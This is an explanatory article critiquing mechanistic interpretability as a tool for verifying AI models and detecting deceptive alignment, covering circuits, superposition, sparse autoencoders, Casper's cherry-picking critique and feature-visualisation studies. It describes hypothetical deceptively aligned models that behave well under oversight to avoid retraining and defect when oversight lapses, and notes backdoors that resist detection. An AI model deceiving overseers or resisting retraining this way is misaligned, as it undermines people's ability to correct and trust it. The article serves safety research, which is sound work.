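# Critiques of mechanistic interpretability as a way to verify AI models and detect deceptive alignment

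## Circuits-style interpretability and the safety case for it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. A neural network is a program made mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs score well on some task. Nobody writes the steps the trained network follows, and reading the weights directly reveals very little, since a modern language model has billions of them. Researchers try to recover the steps, much as an engineer reconstructs source code from a compiled program. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the most ambitious aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

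Mechanistic interpretability appeals to people worried about advanced AI because someone who could read what a model computes might be able to show that it will never do certain things, or catch a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blogger's 2026 history of the subject, such hopes drew tens of millions of dollars into the field. Critics, including several who do interpretability research, doubt that the methods can fulfill these hopes.

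### A car detector and its parts

InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories. It was the main specimen for Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the essay that set out the circuits approach. (Chris Olah worked at OpenAI at the time and left to help start Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.) A photograph enters the network as pixel values and passes through a series of layers. Each layer contains units. A unit is a single neuron, or a channel, which is one neuron copied across every position in the image. For any given photograph a unit has an activation, a number that says how strongly it responds. The unit takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before, adds a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU:

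$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + b)$

One unit in the middle of InceptionV1 responds to cars, and it receives strong positive weights from units that respond to car windows and to wheels. Suppose, for illustration, that both weights are 1 and the constant $b$ is −1.5, so the car unit fires only when windows and wheels are both present. A photograph of a car gives the window and wheel units an activation of 1 each, so the car unit gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and fires. A bicycle has wheels but no windows, so the sum is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the car unit stays at zero.

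In this example, windows, wheels and cars are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. The units that represent them and the weights between those units form a circuit, a subset of the network that carries out a particular task. Circuits-style interpretability is the branch of the field that explains a network as features joined by weights into small algorithms.

Researchers can check that the unit responds to cars by collecting dataset exemplars, the real photographs that activate it most strongly. They can also start from noise and adjust an image until the unit activates strongly, which gives a synthetic picture called a feature visualisation. To find out how components depend on each other, they use ablation, which means removing or replacing one component's activation and measuring what changes downstream. If they set the wheel unit to zero while the network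 processes a photograph of a car, the car unit's activation drops from 0.5 to zero, which is causal evidence that it depends on the wheel unit.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict some property, such as whether the photograph contains a car. A probe can succeed on the layer *before* the car unit, because windows and wheels together predict cars very well, even though nothing in that layer has yet combined them. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of a dog's head, which a probe can "detect" in a layer that has only snouts, fur and eyes. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, but not that the network has the concept at that layer or uses it.

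### Why there is no ready-made list of features

Some units in real networks are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether the three had some subtle element in common and concluded that they did not. Polysemantic units make circuit analysis much harder. If a unit that responds to five features feeds another that responds to five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between features.

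The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. On this view, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular combination of units. If wheels have direction $W_1$ and cat faces have direction $W_2$, a picture with both produces roughly $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure how strongly each is present. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but when $n$ is large it has room for many more that are *almost* at right angles.

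Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to understand fully. They trained a network to compress a list of features $x$ into a shorter list of numbers, $h = Wx$, and then rebuild the original as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$. With five features, two dimensions, and features that were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was usually absent, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions. The overlap makes one active feature look like faint activity in others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because they seldom occur together and the ReLU can filter out small amounts of noise. Elhage and colleagues added that it is very unclear how much of this generalises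 to real networks.

If every feature had its own unit, one could list the features by listing the units. Under superposition somebody has to find the directions first. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rewrites the first model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Mood Matters* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into feature strengths, and a decoder turns those back into an approximation of $x$:

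$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one dictionary entry, and there are far more entries than dimensions in $x$. Training penalises both the error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ and the number of entries in use at once. Applied to the layer with the cat-and-car unit, a good SAE would have separate entries for cat faces and car fronts. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calls SAEs a standard tool for language models. However, neither term in the training objective measures whether an entry is meaningful, and *Mood Matters* warns that some learned features may not be interpretable.

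### Two different things one might want to show

Safety arguments for this work appeal to two goals that people often mention in one breath.

Verification means establishing that a model satisfies a stated property on every input in a stated set. If $M(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, $X$ the set and $P$ the property, the claim is that $P(x, M(x))$ holds for all $x$ in $X$. One counterexample refutes this claim, and successful tests prove it only if they cover all of $X$. Otherwise, tests support an estimate of how often the model fails on inputs like those tested. Olah observes that machine learning normally deals in such averages, whereas the claims he wants for safety ("a model will never lie") are about the worst case and about inputs unlike anything in training. $P$ is also hard to write down for a property like "does not lie", though it is easy for "classifies this image as a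 car". Olah suggests that perhaps only deliberate failures matter, but admits that he does not know how to capture "deliberate".

A deceptively aligned model has goals its developers didn't intend, and behaves well because doing so serves those goals while it is overseen. Detecting deceptive alignment therefore requires establishing *why* a model behaves well. For example, two language models could refuse in every test to help forge a document, and produce identical transcripts, for different reasons. One refuses because its developers succeeded in giving it the goals they intended. The other refuses to avoid being retrained, which would take away its current goals.

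Neither goal implies the other. An image classifier that labels a doctored photograph of a car as a toaster violates its specification without being deceptive. A deceptively aligned model could satisfy $P$ on every input in $X$ if $X$ contains only situations where the model still has reason to behave well. Proving that it satisfies $P$ on $X$ would be welcome, but would not reduce the worry about deception.

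### The safety case in four premises

The case for using interpretability against deception rests on four premises, which its advocates seldom lay out in a row:

1. A capable deceptive model can produce any outward behaviour that its overseers look for, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish it from an honest model.
2. The deceptive model's internal computation must still differ from the honest model's.
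3. People can read that difference.
4. The reading is complete enough that finding nothing is evidence that there is nothing to find.

The claim about behaviour is probably the least controversial. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), a position paper, states a version of it in its title. The claim assumes a capable deceiver, since ordinary testing might catch a clumsy one.

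The premise that a deceptive model's internals must differ from an honest model's has to mean that they differ somewhere an auditor can look, either in the weights or in the activations on inputs she has. This is a stronger claim than saying that they differ somewhere. Any two models that would act differently in some situation have weights that differ in some way that matters, but an auditor who watches activations sees them only on the inputs she thought to try. If a model would defect only on seeing a rare sign that oversight has lapsed, then on all other inputs it may compute almost nothing that an honest model would not.

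Whether people can read the difference depends partly on what trained networks are like. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, has pointed to a mathematical result he heard from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In the worst case, someone can plant a backdoor in a two-layer network that is as hard to find as a computationally difficult graph problem is to solve, even for a searcher who has all the weights.

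that as decisive, since networks that come out of ordinary training need not resemble the worst case. It does mean that access to the weights guarantees nothing by itself.

Completeness matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a model is deceptive, and her method catches one deceptive model in ten and never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers her suspicion only to about 9 per cent. If the method catches 99 deceptive models in a hundred, finding nothing lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. A positive finding doesn't require such coverage, because one clear case of a model planning to mislead its overseers would be alarming no matter how much of the network remained unread. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has since raised objections about this kind of reliability.

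### Who has made the case, and how strongly

Olah and colleagues' early claims about circuits were more about science than safety. In 2020 they proposed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur across models. They called all three claims speculative. Their best-studied example was a family of units that they argued detect curves. They gave seven arguments for this, including one based on a replacement circuit whose weights they set by hand, but acknowledged that the units might also respond to something else in rare cases. Such exceptions hardly matter when explaining how a network detects curves, but they matter a good deal when claiming that a model *never* does something.

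Elhage and colleagues linked circuits-style interpretability to safety guarantees in 2022. They argued that listing all of a model's features would let researchers make claims about every feature, which would be a significant step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. It might also expose problems that nobody had thought to look for. In a footnote, they rejected the idea of simply checking that the list has no feature for deception, because a model that represents the world will represent deception too. They hoped instead to show that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain specified circuits, which requires an understanding of those circuits as well as a full list of features.

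This hope came to be called "enumerative safety". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) defines it as a human-understandable explanation of a model's computations in terms of a complete list of its features, which would guarantee that the model will not behave dangerously, for example by deceiving people. The paper calls this an ambitious dream. That same year, Olah described the plan as a "north star" for his team's research, but also as vague and highly speculative, with "a significant chance of not working".

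When SAEs were scaled up, the list of features turned out to be very long. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah reported that an SAE had found 13 million features, including some for individual San Francisco neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the data. He compared these features to dark matter and thought that those below some frequency might be impossible to find without a large gain in efficiency. This is a problem for enumerative safety because the dangerous features may be among the rare ones.

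Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most confident public case in April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared testing for deceit through behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may be of some use but is plainly unreliable. He wanted an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also argued for keeping the scan separate from training. Training may reward a model for appearing aligned, so an independent check is valuable, and the check stops being independent if developers train against it.

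The essay acknowledged that Anthropic's coverage was incomplete. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would put the known share at around 3 per cent. His aim, to "detect most problems", is much weaker than showing that "a model will never lie", just as a medical scan can be good at finding tumours without proving that a patient is healthy. It can therefore tolerate some incompleteness, whereas enumerative safety can tolerate little, if any.

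*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the field's own survey of its unsolved problems, defends reverse engineering on the ground that AI systems and people use different representations and perform different tasks, so human guesses about how a network works are a poor substitute for examining it. The first step it sets out is to decompose the network into parts. One difficulty it lists is that networks do not naturally divide along the lines of their architecture. Superposition is one reason. Researchers have not yet settled what the parts are, and they need to do so before they can ask whether a part is dangerous.

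### Casper's four charges

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, had put the critical case together two years before Amodei's essay. In February 2023 he published the sixth of twelve posts in his *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, and in it he described a research community whose dominant theme was circuits-style work, with verification and the detection of deceptive alignment as its end goals. He made four charges against that work:

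- Cherry-picking: papers build their arguments on selected examples without allowing for how many others the researchers could have selected. This attacks the premise that people can read the difference, since success on a chosen unit says little about the unit that an auditor will need to read.
- Toy tasks: researchers explain how networks do things so simple that a person could guess the mechanism beforehand. This too attacks readability, because a deceptive model's mechanism is unlikely to be one that anybody would guess.
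- Lack of scalability: each explanation takes a large amount of work by human experts. The target here is completeness, which would require such explanations for most of a very large model.
- Failure to do useful things: the work had not produced tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives for finding and fixing faults. If people could already read dangerous differences inside networks, some practical success should have followed, so this is evidence against readability as well.

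None of the four bears on the premises that behaviour can mislead or that a deceptive model must differ inside. Casper accepts much of the motivation. In his interview with Filan, he counted mechanistic interpretability among the few tools that could help expose a deceptively aligned model, and said that in this sense "we really, really need it". Testing a hypothesis about what a network computes seemed tractable to him, but coming up with one seemed about as hard as getting a computer to write programs from a description of what they should do.

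## Cherry-picking and what a chosen example can show

Researchers have to choose which examples to show, and Casper does not object to that. He admits to putting the most favorable examples in the opening figures of his own papers, because they give readers a quick feel for the subject. An example used this way is an illustration, which helps readers understand a claim but isn't evidence for it.

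A chosen example can also be an existence proof. One well-tested car detector in a vision network refutes the claim that none of the network's units represents anything a person could name, however many other units the researchers looked at first. Cherry-picking means selecting examples because they look good and offering them as evidence of what is *usual*, without accounting for the selection. A figure showing six tidy units may well support the claim that such units exist, but it is almost no evidence that units are generally like that.

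Researchers choose units, circuits and tasks, and each choice can mislead. Picking units that are easy to interpret makes the network look more readable than it is. Picking a circuit adds the risk that its parts do not belong together, because a network's units can be grouped in so many ways. Picking the task can hide how few behaviours a method can explain. Casper complained that several well-known papers, including one on how the language model GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence, did not explain how the researchers chose their task. Readers therefore cannot rule out that the researchers tried several tasks and published the one that worked.

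### The argument from numbers

Casper's main example is the essay in which Olah and colleagues set out the circuits approach. A large network contains an enormous number of subnetworks, and anyone who searches widely enough will find a few that look meaningful by accident. The essay presents a handful of subnetworks as coherent circuits and explains how they work, without correcting for how many others the team could have examined. Casper regards its account of curve detection as a very good hypothesis, but he thinks that picking out parts that seem to fit and then telling a story about them is a treacherous way to reach conclusions, and not an acceptable standard for work promoted as a safety measure.

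Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found spots in the fish's brain that seemed to track human emotions, because it tested many spots and did not correct for their number. The paper reproduces the effect in a version of BERT, a language model, that had random weights and so had learned nothing. The experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and tested many summary measures of its activations for a correlation with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some measures passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but according to the paper, these correlations would probably not survive a standard correction for the number of tests.

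Suppose a network has 10,000 units and 1 per cent of them would look coherent to a researcher by chance. About 100 would then look coherent even if the network had learned nothing a person could name, so a paper that displays six of them has not shown that the network learned any such thing. If researchers checked all 10,000 units and found 400 coherent ones, they could conclude that roughly 300 were not flukes. But they could not tell which 300, and each of the 400 would still have a one-in-four chance of being a fluke.

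Now suppose that someone draws 100 units at random from the same network, and that judges find 60 of them interpretable. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

$0.6 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\dfrac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}}$

or roughly 50 to 70 per cent. This licenses a claim about the typical unit, by those judges' standards, which no number of hand-picked units could do. It doesn't license trust in any particular judgement, since a judge may find a false explanation convincing. It also does less for an auditor than one might hope. If the mechanism she needs to read runs through five units, and she can read each with probability 0.6 independently of the others, she can read all five only about 8 per cent of the time. Even if the judges found all 100 sampled units interpretable, the 95 per cent limit would still allow about 3 per cent of the network's units to be unreadable, which is 300 units.

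Chance matches are a much bigger problem for circuits, because a layer of 1,000 units contains about 166 million sets of three. If one set in a million looked like a sensible mechanism by chance, that layer would hold about 166 spurious circuits. Casper also points to a result by Ramanujan and colleagues, who showed that deleting the weights that don't help with a task can be enough to make a network perform it. So when researchers search for a subnetwork that does a task and find one, the search may have created it.

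This overstates the problem somewhat, because nobody inspects 166 million triples. Researchers usually start from one unit and follow its largest weights, so they make far fewer comparisons, though they seldom record how many. They can also measure the chance rate instead of guessing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on versions of the network with scrambled weights, to see whether the real network's result stands out. With 20 scrambled versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test need not take much compute. The test also catches errors that a correction for multiple comparisons misses, since some effects are much too large to be statistical flukes yet no larger in a trained network than in a random one.

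### What the typical unit is like

Olah and colleagues answer part of the charge. They described their examples as illustrative, and before introducing polysemantic units they warned that the essay might be giving "an overly rosy picture". But they also wrote that thousands of hours of studying individual neurons had led them to believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases the typical direction, is understandable. Chosen examples cannot support this claim about frequency. A tally of everything they studied, including the failures, could support it, but the essay does not contain one. They promised later overviews of all the features they understood, but these would settle the matter only if they also counted the units that nobody could explain.

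Casper also worries that, even if no reader is misled, rewarding striking examples will gradually lead researchers to favour methods that do well in the best case over those that do well in the average or worst case. One method might explain 2 units in 100 very well and produce nonsense for the rest, while another gives a rough but accurate account of 70 in 100. The first would make better figures for a paper, but an auditor looking for deception should prefer the second, because she can't choose which units matter. I expect researchers in the field would find this effect hard to notice, since every published result would look like progress.

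### The curve detectors

Researchers can best answer the multiple-comparisons argument by choosing a unit and then collecting new evidence about it, because the selection does not bias evidence gathered afterwards. If each of the 100 units that looked coherent by chance has a 1 per cent chance of passing a new, independent test, only about one will pass, and a second such test will probably eliminate that one too.

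*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) presents extensive evidence about ten units in one layer of InceptionV1, each of which seemed to respond to curves at a particular orientation. For one of the units, the team sampled images at random from every level of activation, from strongly negative to strongly positive, instead of looking only at the images that activated it most. Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 of them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve, without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. His labels separated cleanly by activation. The team also drew artificial curves, varying their radius, orientation and colour, and some of these activated units up to 24 standard deviations above the average for real images.

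The unit fires on about 11 per cent of inputs, mostly weakly. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of the unit's output. They attributed the rest to noisy images and to labelling errors, since some images that Cammarata had marked as having no curve did contain a faint one. They also found that barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and called the detectors fragile.

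*Curve Circuits* (2021) traced the units back through the weights and compared a hand-set replacement circuit with the original. The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. It is hard to see how a wrong account of the weights could have produced a working copy. Casper himself granted that the curve-detector work left little room for reasonable doubt.

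He did not accept that it shows much about other units. Cammarata and colleagues explained why they had picked curves: artificial ones are easy to draw, the units lie only a few layers from the pixels, and curves are a modest step up from the edge detectors that nearly everyone accepts. These are good reasons for choosing a test case, but they also give us reason to expect an unusually easy one. Careful study of single neurons also left more to learn about curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes a later search of the same network with an SAE. The comparison first required repairing a widely used copy of InceptionV1, because small differences in one kind of layer significantly altered the model's behaviour.

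### Claims that could turn out to be false

A young science needs existence proofs, and in 2020 researchers still disagreed about whether networks had meaningful features. A commentary from that year praised Olah and colleagues for offering "specific, concrete, testable claims" that researchers might build a field on. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) were less impressed by this style of work, arguing in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers too often assume, without checking, that an individual example represents the phenomenon it illustrates. A striking picture makes people feel that they understand something whether or not the picture is accurate, so Leavitt and Morcos advised readers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

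Their remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. They take one idea and strengthen it in stages:

- Very weak: neurons that respond selectively to features are the foundation of a network's function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" is too vague.
- Weak: if selectivity matters, a network will contain selective neurons. This could fail, but finding some such neurons proves little without a baseline for how many to expect by chance.
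- Average: if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons will make the network less accurate.
- Strong: ablating neurons selective for curves will reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, ablating those directions will do more damage.

The claim that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks" is uncomfortably hard to test. The claim that similar features recur in different models is much easier to test, since anyone can look for them in another model. The curve-detector studies showed far more than the weak hypothesis requires, including in detail what the units respond to and how the network builds them. But none of the seven arguments that Olah and colleagues listed for curve detectors measures how much accuracy the network loses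 when the detectors are removed.

That omission matters because a unit can be easy to describe and still have little effect on what the model does. Leavitt and Morcos cite a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, which tracked whether a review was positive. When other researchers ablated it, the model's ability to detect sentiment barely changed. Leavitt and Morcos also trained image classifiers while penalising units for responding to some categories much more than others. The networks mostly performed well without such selective units, and some performed better. These results show that finding a unit that responds to something recognisable does not establish that the unit is important. They do not refute circuits-style interpretability, which allows features to be directions across many units, and responding to a category is different from responding to curves.

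As their one exception, Leavitt and Morcos accept that proving something exists is informative when there was strong prior evidence against it. The curve detectors partly qualify, since many researchers doubted that units tracked meaningful properties, though doubt is weaker than contrary evidence. Mechanistic work has also become more falsifiable since then. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that causal and mechanistic studies more often state hypotheses that are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It adds that a properly falsifiable claim about a fault in a model would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it and clear criteria for success, and that structural limitations in current methods hinder this.

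### Ten predictions about *Scaling Monosemanticity*

On 5 May 2024, Casper tried to test the field's habits by publishing ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, with a probability for each. The paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, appeared on 21 May and applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet. Casper gave his verdict the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). The wording of the predictions is still available in a question on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

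| What the paper would do | Casper's probability | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Met |
| Change the model's behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Met |
| Give a hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task | 80% | Met |
| Fine-tune the model through the SAE and beat standard low-cost methods | 20% | Not met |
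| Show that a model running through its SAE loses harmful abilities nobody had foreseen | 20% | Not met |
| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data represented, competitively with other methods | 25% | Not met |
| Find and fix a new fault that the data did not represent | 5% | Not met |
| Use the SAE to detect anomalies such as jailbreaks | 15% | Not met |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | Not met |
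| Make arbitrary edits to the model, not ones picked to suit the SAE | 5% | Not met |

Casper praised the paper's "brilliant experiments" but said that it had underperformed his expectations. He had assigned a probability $p$ to each of ten things the paper might do, and he gave it $1-p$ points for each one it did and $-p$ for each one it did not. The three successes earned 0.26 points and the seven failures lost 1.00, for a total of −0.74. This is a small shortfall, equivalent to expecting 3.74 successes and getting three. If the predictions were independent, his probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that all seven would fail. He had also remarked that two of the seven, fine-tuning through the SAE and removing unforeseen abilities, would not really count as interpretability.

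Which results Casper counted as met is more informative than how many. For those results, researchers could pick the features or the task after seeing what the SAE had found. Most of the others required the method to solve a problem that someone else had set, or to beat an alternative. Casper called the paper's successes "streetlight" demonstrations, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. When a commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked whether steering the model with SAE features wasn't already a practical task, Casper replied that a fair test would start from a predetermined list of edits, use SAEs to make them, and compare the results with those of other editing methods. He conceded that the large initial cost of training an SAE makes a fair comparison difficult.

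Other commenters defended the paper's aims. Chris Leong argued that it was important to learn whether the technique worked on larger models, and that independent researchers could run the missing tests but not the scaling experiment. That seems right, and it makes the paper a valuable existence proof. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also found the work useful but thought people systematically overrated it. He noted that testing for deceptive alignment by enumerative safety would probably require much more precise results and technology that is much harder to develop.

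Aaron Scher examined a feature that Anthropic had labelled as concerning dangerous AI and found highly relevant text among the examples that activated it only weakly. He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the example he quoted. That was legitimate because he was claiming only that such cases exist, which is enough to cast doubt on whether a monitor could ignore weak activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the opposite problem with the best-known feature in Anthropic's paper, which is named after the Golden Gate Bridge. It reports that most of the text that activates this feature has nothing to do with the bridge. The name describes the strongest examples, so the choice of inputs can mislead even when nobody has cherry-picked the feature.

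Casper then suggested that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's interpretability agenda better than practical safety work does. He blamed its publicity for a policy memo that said researchers had solved the problem of opaque models. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda replied that a16z, the investment firm that wrote the memo, was at fault, since Anthropic had been clear that much remained to be done. Casper called these points basically fair, but maintained that sentences like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contribute to the misunderstanding. Without a stated proportion, many readers will take that sentence to mean that most of an SAE's features are interpretable, though it is true if only some are.

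The Manifold question asked whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no". Its creator had presumed they hadn't and invited anyone who disagreed to make a case, so the result is only a rough check. It also doesn't show how many of the ten they did achieve.

### Failures and denominators in later work

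Some later work reports more than a few chosen examples. In a follow-up on steering Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic listed every feature it had studied in connection with social bias and political ideology, and measured the effects on two standard benchmarks. Researchers can also draw features at random or have a language model score them, and in August 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team described its evaluations of how interpretable SAE features are. Automatic scoring can cover far more features than people can inspect, which largely removes the problem of selection, but it does not establish that a high-scoring explanation is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which SAEs produced apparently interpretable features from language models with random weights, so a high average score needs to be compared with the score for a random network.

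Reports of failure have also become easier to find, including from Anthropic. In 2025 it published a success rate for its attribution graphs, which trace the steps behind a single output. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff and fellows, tested whether tools that read activations help AI agents predict how a model's behaviour will change when someone edits its prompt. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

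These cases show that such reporting is feasible, but not that it is normal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still asks researchers to state their uncertainty, test against random networks and say which alternative explanations they have not ruled out. It notes that one common measure of how well a causal explanation fits a network is typically reported as a single figure with no margin of error, although it is calculated from a finite sample.

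The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Casper also wants exploration to continue, as long as researchers label it honestly. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 includes such a label, asking readers to treat its results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. The label is not enough when someone cites those findings as evidence that a model is safe, because an auditor then needs to know how often the method failed.

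## Feature visualisations of chosen and typical units

Casper's most visible example of cherry-picking involves synthetic images called feature visualisations. Published examples are often beautiful, and a reader can usually tell at once what the unit seems to detect. Several groups have measured how much these images help people understand a unit, using random units as well as chosen ones, so this charge, unusually, can be checked against data.

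### How researchers make the images

Write $f(x)$ for a unit's activation on an image $x$, with the network's weights held fixed. Activation maximisation looks for the image with the highest activation:

$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$

No formula gives the answer directly, so researchers climb towards it. They start from random noise, calculate how the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it:

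$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the program repeats the step many times. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, this finds only a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve. A very different image might activate the unit more.

On its own the procedure gives poor pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article that popularised the method, found that the image fills up with noise and fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real life. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty $R(x)$ for looking unnatural, with a number $\lambda$ that sets how much the penalty counts:

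$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\, f(x) - \lambda R(x) \,]$

A common penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large in a noisy image. For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightnesses $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a unit's activation is $2x_1 - x_2$. With no penalty, the best image is white next to black. If $R(x) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the best image is white next to mid-grey when $\lambda = 1$, and white next to light grey when $\lambda = 2$. The unit is the same in all three cases, but a viewer would see a sharp edge, a soft edge or hardly any edge, depending on the researcher's choice of $\lambda$.

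Before each step, the program also randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so the search favours broader shapes over patterns that activate the unit only when their pixels line up exactly. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and scale changes of up to 5 per cent, over 2,560 steps. The team also took its steps in a coordinate system based on spatial frequencies, which made the images look much better. They couldn't tell whether this only sped up the search or also changed which image it found.

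These techniques have drawbacks. A smoothing penalty discourages real edges along with the noise. Some researchers also use a second model, trained on photographs, to keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike results, but nobody can be sure which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the second model. The unit does respond to the finished image in every case, but the image's clarity is partly the researchers' work and shouldn't be taken as a property of the unit.

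A single image can mislead too. One unit's picture contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The 2017 team then generated a set of images for the unit, with an added term that rewarded them for differing from each other. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the team concluded that the unit mostly responded to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog.

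### Casper's comparison

Casper compared the images on the cover of the 2017 article with random ones from a deep layer of the Inception-v4 network. The random images came from Microscope, a website that OpenAI describes as a collection of visualisations of "every significant layer and neuron" in eight vision models. Casper found them quite a bit less "lucid" than the cover images and said, as someone who often works with feature visualisations, that they were typical.

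The comparison shows that the cover gives a poor idea of what a visitor to Microscope will find. It isolates the effect of selection less well, because the cover images come from a different network, InceptionV1. Researchers had tuned the method mostly on InceptionV1, so some of the murkiness might come from applying it to a network it doesn't suit. The 2017 team had also published an appendix visualising every channel in InceptionV1, so readers could compare chosen and typical units in the same network, although far more people will have seen the cover than the appendix.

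A bigger gap in the argument is that Casper compares how clear the images look, but an auditor needs to predict what the unit will do. Nobody can tell whether an image will help her do that just by looking at it. A muddy image may still contain a colour or texture that lets her pick out the photographs that activate the unit, and a crisp image of a dog's head may mislead her if the unit responds to fur.

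### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment most relevant to Casper's charge. Participants chose which of two photographs strongly activated a particular unit of InceptionV1. To help them, most trials also showed nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that drove its activation very low. In each of these trials, the references were either feature visualisations made by the 2017 method or real photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline.

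The first study tested ten people familiar with networks of this kind. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with photographs, and did little better than chance (50 per cent) with no references. With photographs they were also more confident, and their correct answers were on average 3.7 seconds faster. A second study tested 10 experts and 13 lay people, and the two groups did equally well. With the same number of references as in the first study, the gap was wider, at 72 per cent correct with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. With one strongly activating image as the only reference, the figures were about 65 and 73 per cent.

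Of the 45 units in the first study, Borowski and colleagues drew 36 at random and picked nine because they looked easy to interpret, most of them from the overview in *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant for synthetic references (p = .18) or for photographs (p = .59). The researchers found a significant effect when they analysed both kinds of reference together (p = .035), and concluded that hand-picking may help a little.

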